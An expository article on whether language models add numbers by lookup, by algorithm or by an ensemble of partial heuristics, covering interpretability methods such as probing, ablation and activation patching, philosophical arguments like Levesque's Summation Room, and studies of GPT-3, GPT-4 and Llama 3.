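# Arithmetic in language models: many partial heuristics instead of one algorithm or a lookup table

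## What it means to look up a sum, compute it or piece it together

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given the prompt "36+59=", a capable model continues with "95". Nobody wrote an addition routine into it, so whatever produces the 95 developed as the network learned to predict text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, often use small sums as a test case. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied this prompt because adding small numbers is among the simplest things that both most language models and most adults can do.

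Three accounts could explain how the model gets the 95. It may have memorized the answer, as people memorize 7×8. It may follow a procedure such as column addition. Or it may apply many partial rules at once, none of which yields 95 by itself, and give the answer with the most support. Most studies of model internals since 2024 favour the partial rules, but that result means little until the three accounts are defined precisely enough to make different predictions.

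### Lookup, algorithm, heuristic

*Lookup* means retrieving a stored answer to the whole problem without using that problem's relation to others. Column addition isn't lookup, even though it involves recalling facts such as 6+9=15, because each fact answers only part of the problem. Finding 36+58 in a table and adding one to get 36+59 isn't lookup either, because it uses a relation between two sums. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and about half a million pairs of whole numbers whose sum is below 1,000, so a network with billions of adjustable weights has room for a complete table of either set.

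A model that relies on lookup has no stored answer for a sum that was missing from its training text, so people often treat success on new sums as proof of computation. Its errors should mostly fall on sums that the training text rarely included or got wrong, and a wrong answer need not be close to the right one. Deleting the entry for 36+59 should make the model fail on that sum but not on 36+58 or 37+59.

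An *algorithm* is a fixed procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its domain. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of addition errors, describes the usual one for addition: line the numbers up, add column by column from the right, and carry a one whenever a column comes to more than 9. For 36+59, the right-hand column gives 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1, and then 3+5+1 gives 9. The procedure works even if nobody has added these two numbers before. A machine can still make mistakes in following a correct procedure, and the errors then show which step went wrong. Bie and colleagues look for misaligned numbers and for carries wrongly made or missed. In 36+59, misalignment gives 419 or 626, and a missed carry gives 85. Removing a component should cause equally systematic errors. Without the carrying step, every sum that needs a carry comes out wrong,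 while 31+52, which needs none, is still 83.

A *heuristic* is a partial rule that applies to some inputs and favours a set of answers without settling on one. "If the numbers end in 6 and 9, the answer ends in 5" is always right, but it allows every number ending in 5. "A number in the thirties plus one in the fifties makes something from 80 to 98" leaves nineteen candidates. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, use the word a little differently. They studied how models decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, and they call a rule a heuristic if, followed on its own, it disagrees with the correct rule for at least one input. "The bigger numeral is the bigger length" always gives a single answer, which is wrong in this case. So a rule can be partial because it leaves several answers possible or because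 it is sometimes wrong. The first is probably more important for sums, which have hundreds of possible answers instead of two.

An *ensemble of heuristics* is a set of many heuristics that act at once and whose combined effects determine the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, call it a "bag of heuristics". Sasaki and colleagues write the idea as a weighted sum, $A = \sum_j w_j c_j$, where each $c_j$ is one cue and $w_j$ is its weight. An ensemble should get many new sums right, though not necessarily all, because its rules concern last digits and rough sizes instead of particular pairs of numbers. It should fail where the rules are weak or favour different answers. Sasaki and colleagues did find that the models' mistakes about lengths and weights were concentrated where the numeral and the unit favoured different answers and their effects nearly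 cancelled out. Wrong sums should also be partly right, for example with the correct last digit but the wrong tens digit, or with roughly the right size but the wrong last digit. Removing one heuristic should slightly weaken the model's support for the correct answer on many sums, mainly those to which the rule applies, and should cause errors only where that answer was barely ahead.

These predictions overlap. An answer of 85 is consistent with both a lost carry and an ensemble whose rules about size were too weak. Sasaki and colleagues also point out that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model. Behaviour alone will therefore often fail to distinguish an ensemble from an algorithm that sometimes makes mistakes. Telling them apart depends largely on the predictions about removing components, and testing those requires knowing what the components are.

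### From four tokens to a vote

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that processes text as a sequence of *tokens*. A token may be a word, part of a word or a number. In Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 999 is one token, which is why Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) chose Llama 3 for *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. "36+59=" is then four tokens, and the answer is one. Qwen3, from Alibaba, instead mostly splits numbers into single digits, so it has to produce the 9 of 95 before the 5.

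The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). The vector at each token position, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, and that result stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

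Two kinds of component read and write the vectors at each token position. The first kind, *attention heads*, copies information from earlier token positions to later ones. The model needs them to compute the sum because the vector at "=" initially contains no information about 36 or 59. *All for One* (2025) reports that the calculation itself happens at that last position, after information about the operands has arrived from the other tokens.

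*MLP neurons* work at one position at a time. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, the block of neurons that follows attention in each layer.) In the notation of Naganna and colleagues, slightly simplified, the block's output is

$$y = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the vector read from the residual stream. Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which is the pattern it responds to, and a value $v_i$, which is the vector it writes. The function $\sigma$ turns the match between $x$ and $k_i$ into a strength. Training fixes both $k_i$ and $v_i$, so from one prompt to the next only the strength varies. This way of looking at neurons goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who found that keys match patterns in the training text and that values favour the tokens likely to come next. Nikankin and colleagues give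 an arithmetical case from Llama 3: one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

Those scores are the *logits*. After the last layer the model takes the final vector at "=" and multiplies it by a fixed vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ it knows. The result is that token's logit, and the highest logit marks the likeliest answer. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too:

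$$\text{logit}(t) = u_t \cdot x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} u_t \cdot h + \sum_{\text{neurons}} a_i\,(u_t \cdot v_i)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original token vector, $h$ is what a head wrote at that position, and $a_i$ is a neuron's strength. A rescaling step before the multiplication affects all the terms alike and does not change which token scores highest. Every head and neuron thus adds to or subtracts from the score of every candidate. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) describes the MLP layers this way, as additive updates that promote particular tokens. A neuron can also affect the scores indirectly, by writing something that later neurons respond to.

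Here is a toy vote on 36+59. All the logits are invented.

| Candidate | "Thirties plus fifties": favours 80 to 98 | "Ends in 6, ends in 9": favours numbers ending in 5 | "Both in the upper half of their decade": favours 90 to 98 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 94 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| **95** | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | **6.5** |
| 105 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

No single rule picks out 95, but 95 has the highest total. Its lead of 1.5 over 85 makes it about four and a half times as probable. Removing the last-digit rule makes all the numbers from 90 to 98 tie, and removing the upper-half rule makes 85 and 95 tie. Without the rule about thirties and fifties, 95 still wins by the same margin, so an experimenter who removed only that rule might wrongly conclude that it contributed nothing.

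### One pass, or working on paper

A *forward pass* is one run of the network from the input to the next token. Whether a model looks up a sum, computes it or pieces it together is a question about what happens within a single pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, a pass allows only a limited number of successive steps. A model can get more only by writing a token and feeding it back in, which is the starting point of *Ceiling of a Task* (2026). Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured the difference on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps. Llama-3.1-8B solved 13.8% of them when it had to answer straight away and 73.6% when it could write out its working. (The direct answers could run to 32 tokens, so they were not limited to one pass, but this left little room for working.) *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain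 of Thought* (2023) proves, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that transformers of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length without written steps. A single two-digit sum is far too short to run into that limit.

A model that writes "6+9=15, carry the 1" is following column addition in its written output, regardless of what happens inside each forward pass. A model with a calculator doesn't have to add at all. Bie and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually got its sums from short Python scripts, and its remaining mistakes came from not using the tool or from miscopying the tool's output.

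Recent systems rely heavily on written working. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models without it did very well on addition but very poorly on multiplication, and that reasoning models used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out rather than to more reasoning within a pass. A current model's good arithmetic scores are therefore weak evidence about how its network adds.

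### Reading a part and changing a part

One way to study what happens inside a pass is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the last digit of the answer, from the model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but later layers may never use it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns. A vector that holds both 36 and 59, for example, contains everything needed to get 95, so a powerful enough probe can do the addition itself and produce an answer that the model has not yet computed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses.

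A probe can read information accurately from a model's internal state without showing where that information affects the output. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), probes identified with 100% accuracy which task a model had picked up from the examples in its prompt, yet transplanting the internal state at any single position switched the task in 0% of cases. Transplanting the states at nearly all positions together did switch the task, so the information mattered. Changing a component while holding the prompt and the rest of the network fixed avoids this problem, because any difference in the output then comes from the change.

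*Ablation* is the bluntest such change. The experimenter disables a component by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. If the neuron for results between 150 and 180 is set to zero on the prompt "226−68=", the correct answer, 158, loses that neuron's direct contribution to its logit, and so do 157 and 159. If 158 no longer has the highest logit, the model needed the neuron. If the answer stays the same, the conclusion is less clear, because networks sometimes contain backup components that become active when the usual one is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

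*Activation patching* replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". One runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one internal vector copied over from the Eiffel run. If the answer moves to "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. The choice of prompts decides what the test can detect: between "36+59=" and "36+52=", only components that depend on the second number's last digit can have an effect. Nikankin and colleagues wanted to catch everything involved in arithmetic, so they used quite different pairs, such as "226−68=" and "21+17=". For this pair, their score for a component simplifies to

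$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_{38}}{p_{38}} + \frac{p_{158}}{q_{158}}\right) - 1$$

where 158 is the original answer, 38 is the other prompt's answer, and $p$ and $q$ are an answer's probabilities before and after the patch. The score is 0 if the patch changes nothing, and high if it makes 38 much more likely or 158 much less likely.

The components with high scores make up a candidate *circuit*, the subset that does most of the work on the task. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the model's behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

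$$F = \frac{NL(\text{circuit}) - NL(\text{nothing})}{NL(\text{full model}) - NL(\text{nothing})}$$

$NL$ is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, and "nothing" means the model with every component set to its average. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. Nikankin and colleagues report 0.96 for their arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B, averaged over the four operations, and take this to mean that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. That reading is generous, because $NL$ can be high even when the model answers wrongly. If the correct answer, 95, had a logit of 4.9 and 85 had 5.0, $NL$ would be 0.98, but the model would answer 85. A faithfulness of 0.96 shows that the correct answer's logit stays at or near the highest, but it doesn't show that the circuit still gets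 96% of the sums right.

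## The argument from behaviour: sums too new to have been memorized

For years the main reason to think that language models compute was their success on new sums, which anyone can test without access to a model's internals. The reasoning is an *exclusion argument*, which infers that a subject has a capacity because nothing else could have produced its answers. For addition it runs:

1. A correct answer comes either from lookup or from computation, in the sense of following an algorithm for addition.
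2. The model answered these sums correctly, and lookup cannot have supplied the answers.
3. So the model computed them.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to reject a premise. Critics have mostly questioned premise 2, asking whether a lookup table could have produced the answers after all. Studies of model internals test premise 1, because it rules out an ensemble of heuristics. Premise 1 would be true by definition if "computation" meant everything except lookup, but the conclusion would then mean only that the model did not use a table.

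### The Summation Room

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine with no intelligence that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. If the test has a maximum length, only finitely many conversations are possible, so a large enough table could list a sensible reply for every point in each of them. The machine would look up the conversation so far and print the listed reply. Block concluded that behaviour alone does not make a system intelligent.

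In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque objected that "large enough" may mean impossibly large. He was arguing mainly against John Searle, whose Chinese Room contains a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a book. Nobody knows what such a book would contain, so Levesque switched to addition, a task for which the book's contents are well understood. In his *Summation Room*, a person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return each list's sum with the help of a book.

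Book A is a table. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number, each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers. The last level gives the sum. Levesque grants that a person who uses Book A is not adding. But the book would need $(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$ entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$. (The usual estimate is nearer $10^{80}$, which strengthens his argument.) A partial table with $10^{20}$ entries, about as many as anyone could store in 2009, would have only a one in $10^{180}$ chance of covering a randomly chosen list.

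Book B is closer to a pamphlet, with a 10×10 table of single-digit sums and four short procedures, each of which uses the one before. The first reads an entry from the table, the second adds one digit to a three-digit number, the third adds up a column of twenty digits, and the last works through the columns from right to left and carries. Together they perform column addition. Levesque argues that someone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if they don't know that the symbols stand for numbers.

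The remaining possibility is a more devious book that is neither a table nor a method of addition. Levesque considers this in his fifth section, starting with two odd cases. Book D works like Book B but has a 100×100 table and handles the columns two at a time. With Book C, the person adds the twenty numbers one after another, using a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Levesque counts both as addition, in base 100 and in base ten billion, because the person still has to combine stored answers into new ones. He argues more generally that once a table would be too large, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, operate on the pieces and put the results together. In his view, a procedure that does this without outside help, and works for any list of numbers or can easily be adapted to do so, is addition, however roundabout. He compares it to a fast multiplication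 method from 1962, which is still multiplication even though it looks nothing like the school method and needs on the order of $n^{1.58}$ steps for $n$-digit numbers instead of $n^2$.

Levesque's argument depends on the book working for "any list". An ensemble of heuristics also takes numbers apart, but it can be wrong on some lists. Levesque doesn't need to discuss a book that gets most lists right and some wrong, because the person in his room never makes a mistake. Language models do make mistakes, so his argument doesn't rule out heuristics for them as a third option, as it does for the person in the room.

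Levesque also concedes that he would not say the person could add if the room received only pairs of ten-digit numbers and the person had memorized all $10^{20}$ answers. This matters for short sums, because size rules out lookup only when the task is large enough.

### How large a table would fit in a model

The sums researchers give language models are much smaller than Levesque's. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), or 175,000 for every pair. Llama3-8B has about 8,000 for every pair.

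A rough calculation shows when a full table of sums becomes too large for a network to store. Suppose the network can store one bit per parameter and uses every parameter to store sums. Two numbers of up to three digits add up to at most 1,998, which takes 11 bits to store, so a table covering all one million pairs takes 11 million bits, or 11 million parameters.

| Digits in each number | Pairs | Bits per answer | Size of table in bits | Compared with 8 billion parameters | Compared with 175 billion parameters |
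|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 8 | 80,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 1 million | 11 | 11 million | 0.14% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 100 million | 15 | 1.5 billion | 19% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 10 billion | 18 | 180 billion | 22 times too large | slightly too large |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 21 | 21 trillion | 2,600 times too large | 120 times too large |

The assumption of one bit per parameter is crude, but each extra digit multiplies the number of pairs by 100, so even ten times the storage would add at most one digit to the table. A complete table would therefore be too large to store for numbers of about five or six digits or more. Size does not rule out a table for 36+59, or for any sum that Llama 3 can answer with a single token.

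Even if a model has room for a table of answers, it can store only the answers that appeared in its training text. For short numbers, premise 2 therefore depends on what that text contained.

### The search through GPT-3's training data

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems of each kind, with some worked examples in the prompt. It got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. To check whether it could have memorized the answers, they searched the training data for the three-digit test problems, written as "a + b =" or "a plus b", or in the corresponding forms for subtraction. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions (0.85%) and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions (0.1%).

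At 80.2% accuracy, GPT-3 got about 1,604 additions right. Even if all 17 matches were among them, nearly 1,590 correct answers had no match. If the test problems were typical, about 8,500 of the million possible three-digit additions appeared in the training data in those two forms. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 could have memorized only a trivial fraction of its correct answers. It also often failed to carry a 1, which suggested to them that it was trying to do the calculation rather than looking up the answer in a table.

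The search is good evidence, but it has gaps. It would miss a sum set out in columns, in a spreadsheet or with words such as "makes". It also covered only three-digit problems, and two-digit sums, which GPT-3 always got right, are presumably far more common in ordinary text. Five-digit sums are the hardest to explain by lookup, because few of them can have appeared in the training text and a full table would exceed GPT-3's capacity, though only slightly, even if the network stored nothing else. Premise 2 is therefore most secure for five-digit sums, but GPT-3 did worst on these, getting only 9 to 10% right.

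The argument from carrying errors has a different weakness. A missed carry is evidence against a lookup table, because an answer that is wrong by exactly ten or a hundred is unlikely to be a badly stored fact. But it doesn't show that the model has a carrying step, because an ensemble of heuristics whose rules about size are too weak can make the same mistake, such as answering 85 for 36+59.

GPT-3 appears to have retrieved some answers whole. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that it correctly answered 99999999 for 12345678+87654321, a sum that probably occurs on many web pages. When the researchers dropped the last digit of the second number, GPT-3 still gave 99999999 instead of 21111110. This single anecdote fits lookup very well, but a model that looks up one famous sum may still handle ordinary ones differently.

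A researcher who trains a network from scratch can know exactly which sums were in its training data. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) generated all 16,384 sums of two seven-digit binary numbers and kept a quarter of them out of the training set. Outsiders cannot hold sums out of a commercial model's training data, and they usually cannot search that data either.

### Common numbers and unfamiliar bases

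Two studies of older models gave evidence against computation. The earlier one was a direct reply to OpenAI's search. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) argued that looking for exact phrases misses simpler statistical patterns. They used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose training text, the 800-gigabyte Pile, is public, so they could count how often each number appears in it. They asked it questions such as "What is 24 plus 18?" and ranked the results by the frequency of the first number. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 88.2% of the additions right overall, but its accuracy was 16.8 points higher for the most frequent tenth of first numbers than for the least frequent tenth. When they ranked the sums by how often the first number appeared within a few words of the answer, the gap was 21.9 points.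 For multiplication, where overall accuracy was 35.9%, the gap between frequent and infrequent first numbers was 77.6 points.

A system that follows an algorithm should do about equally well with 23 and 24, but lookup is only one possible explanation of why GPT-J did better with more frequent numbers. A table of sums would depend on how often whole sums occur, which the frequency of a single number predicts poorly. Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, and a sum like 20+35 is easier by nearly any method because it needs no carrying. Or training may have given the model a better internal representation of the numbers that appeared most often. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim and acknowledged that they might have missed confounding factors. Their result does show that GPT-J's accuracy at addition varied with the numbers involved, which wouldn't happen with exact column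 addition.

Newer models are too accurate on simple sums to leave much room for such a gap. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 both got 100% of the test additions right, OLMo 2 7B got 99% and Gemma 2 9B got 98.5%. The frequency of a number might still affect how far the right answer scores above the alternatives, but accuracy can't show this when nearly every answer is right.

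In the other study, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules instead of the numbers. They asked models to add two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 11, for example, 36+59 is 94, because 6+9 is one eleven and four ones, so one writes 4, carries 1 and gets 3+5+1 = 9. The procedure is the same as in base 10 except that a carry happens at eleven. Wu and colleagues expected a model with a general procedure for addition to do about equally well in every base. These are the percentages of correct answers:

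| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no request for steps | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4, no request for steps | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, asked to think step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4, steps and 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Misunderstanding the bases probably explains little of GPT-4's drop in accuracy. Wu and colleagues also asked the models which number comes next in each base, and GPT-4 was right at least 90% of the time. Familiarity seems to matter more, since GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten.

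Wu and colleagues concluded that models have some skill that transfers between bases but also rely on procedures that work only in the usual one, so reasoning and reciting can coexist. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues took the smaller drop in base 10 as a sign of memorization, but memorization of whole sums is an unlikely explanation. There are 100 million four-digit sums, and OpenAI's search had matched fewer than one in a hundred of the three-digit ones. GPT-4's training text may have contained many more, but it very probably did not contain four-fifths of all four-digit sums.

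It is more likely that GPT-4 had learned something specific to base 10 that also worked for sums it had never seen. This could be either an algorithm or a set of heuristics. An algorithm written only for base 10 would add any two base-10 numbers correctly but fail in base 11. A heuristic such as "numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5" would also fail there. The test therefore counts against a general concept of addition, but it can't distinguish an algorithm from heuristics. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the bases aren't equally hard. Base 11 needs an extra digit symbol, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average.

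Their results are for models from early 2023, but researchers still use the method. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes a test set that pairs ordinary sums with sums in other bases, such as 14+57 = 73 in base 8. According to *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), models that were good at ordinary addition did badly in other tests when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, and sometimes gave different answers to A+B and B+A. The second failure is more telling because it doesn't involve new notation, and column addition gives the same result in either order.

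Replacing the symbols can also make a test too hard. *Nothing from Something* (2026) taught arithmetic to Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B using new tokens for the digits and signs, to keep the models from relying on arithmetic they had already seen. The models were no better than much smaller ones at handling a zero they had not seen in training. But a new token starts with no meaning, and even a perfect procedure for the other nine digits would not give it one, so the result is better evidence about how models learn symbols than about whether they add by rule.

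### What success on new inputs can establish

Philosophers who accept that a model has correctly answered new sums disagree about how much this shows. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses unfamiliar inputs to distinguish lookup from processing that relies on representations, which are internal states that carry information about something and help produce the system's behaviour. A multiplication table that stops at 12×12 has no answer for 13×12, but a system that represents numbers and can combine them may find one.

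Yetman's own evidence comes from two experiments outside arithmetic, neither of which fits a table of stored pairs. In one, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible games. The model still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for a model trained without the gap. In the other, Patel and Pavlick gave a model sixty examples that matched colour codes to colour names, then tested it on a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. When they reassigned the codes in a way that kept the relations between colours but broke the familiar pairings, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the pairs randomly, it was 13%.

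Yetman considers a defence of lookup in which the table is "fuzzy" and handles new inputs by grouping them with similar ones. A translator with an entry for "kitten", for example, would also give *chaton* for "kitty". Yetman replies that such a table still relies on representation, because a system must represent the features of its inputs to sort by them. That seems right, but "representation" is a broad term. A model that groups sums by their last digits, groups them again by rough size, and favours the answers that fit both groups would count as using representations, though it would be neither a table of whole sums nor an algorithm for addition. Yetman's conclusion is weaker than the exclusion argument's, which makes it easier to defend.

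Yetman also denies that success on new inputs proves even this much. Suppose Maha picks up her children from school and brings them home by a route she has never driven. She may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happens to work in her town. Someone who knows only that she arrived cannot tell which, so Yetman turns to methods that examine a model's internals.

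In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models do more than apply shallow heuristics. In response to the charge of memorization, they cite a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network first memorized its training examples, then developed a general algorithm, and finally lost the memorized answers. But it was small and trained only on modular addition, whereas a language model learns addition from text that is mostly about other things and may never reach a general solution.

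Writers on language models often consider only the same two options. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw et al., 2025) describes the debate as one between generalization and memorization "similar to a lookup table", and finds that published results support both. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) contrasts arithmetic algorithms with superficial pattern-matching, and favours pattern-matching as the explanation because accuracy falls quickly as numbers grow. Mixed results are unsurprising if models use a third method that looks like computation on some tests and memorization on others.

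In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) raise a more radical doubt, taken from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has never added numbers as large as 57, all their past answers could fit both addition and "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. No finite list of correct answers settles which rule the person was following, and a test on new sums only makes the list longer. Taken alone, this argument counts equally against every human who has learned to add. Barman and colleagues distinguish humans from models because other people keep correcting a human speaker, while a model under test faces a fixed set of questions.

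Their experiments bear more directly on premise 1. Models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer sums. Six remedies from earlier research moved the collapse to longer sums but did not prevent it. In another test, the researchers gave models an explicit rule for adding digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but in 66 of those 90 it wrote at least one wrong step. Some of those errors may be slips of copying or format, but the procedure as the model wrote it out still does not account for the answers. Neither does a full table of five-digit sums, which would be several times too large for a model of that size even at one bit per parameter. Qwen3-32B may have followed some other algorithm within its forward passes, or none.

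## Switching off neurons: heuristics in Llama, Pythia and GPT-J

To learn how a model adds within a forward pass, researchers have to find the components that produce the answer, work out what each one responds to, and disable some of them to see whether the model fails in the expected way. Nikankin and colleagues did this for four models in October 2024 and concluded that all of them relied on heuristics. They built on a 2023 study that had found roughly where in a model the calculation happens, but not how it works.

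### Where in the model the answer appears

In that earlier study, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan asked GPT-J questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" They patched a whole MLP block or attention layer at a time, using pairs of questions with different numbers. Patching had large effects in three places: the first MLP block at the positions of the two numbers, attention layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and the MLP blocks around layer 20 at the last position.

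A late MLP block might have an effect only because it passes on information about the operands. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Only blocks that carry information about the operands should still have an effect, since the operands differ but the result does not. The later MLP blocks at the last position went from 40.2% of the measured effect of all MLP blocks to 4.4%, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. Attention therefore seems to bring the numbers to the last position, where the later MLP blocks produce the answer. These blocks' share was only 4.2% on factual questions, such as which country has a given capital, so they do not play the same part in every task.

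Nikankin and colleagues used the same patching score but went down to single neurons. They gave the models bare problems such as "226−68=", with operands from 0 to 300 and no worked examples, and kept only problems whose answer is a single token. Division meant whole-number division, so 45÷4 is 11. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
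|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

Pythia and GPT-J look better at division than they are, because half of the division problems have the answer 0. GPT-J's 23% accuracy on addition is far below the 88.2% that Razeghi and colleagues measured, but their prompts included two worked examples.

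Nikankin and colleagues found the circuits using only problems that the model had answered correctly, 100 for each operation, and tested the circuits on another 100. This excludes few problems for the Llama models, except for division in the 70B model. For Pythia it excludes 96% of subtractions, and a large part of the rest could be memorized answers or lucky guesses. The evidence for heuristics is therefore much stronger for the Llama models.

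In Llama3-8B, the first MLP block adds information about each number separately. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, another to numbers ending in 8, and another to numbers near 17 or 170. Three attention heads then copy information to the last position, one from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. The circuit worked just as well when Nikankin and colleagues stopped earlier heads from moving other information into the number and operator positions. Each head thus delivers information about a single token, and the model must combine the numbers at the last position. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needed twenty.

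Probes gave consistent results. Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe for every layer and position to pick the correct answer from 1,000 possibilities. The probes succeeded only at the last position, from about layer 16 of 32 onwards. Naganna and colleagues found that accuracy on plain sums and other bare problems first exceeded their fixed cutoff of 50% at layer 19 and reached 92.4% at layer 29. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) instead applied the final scoring step of GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model, to the vectors of earlier layers. For sums up to 99, the correct answer ranked first from around layers 32 to 34 onwards. For larger sums, its probability began to rise around layers 35 to 40, but it ranked first only in the last layer. A gradual rise would be expected if many neurons each add a small contribution, but a procedure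 with several steps could also produce one.

The circuit's faithfulness of 0.96 is reported as an average over the four operations, but the separate scores average 0.95. They were 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.96 for division and 0.90 for multiplication. These scores don't measure accuracy, and they depend on how the experimenters ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that go into any such score, including whether to replace activity with zero, an average or activity from another prompt, and whether to do so at every token or only at some.

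### A few neurons in each layer

Nikankin and colleagues then patched the neurons of the later MLP blocks one at a time and found that very few had a large effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and set the rest of the layer to their averages. Across sixteen layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. The sets for different operations partly overlap. For a pair of operations, an average of 54% of the neurons in at least one of the two sets are in both.

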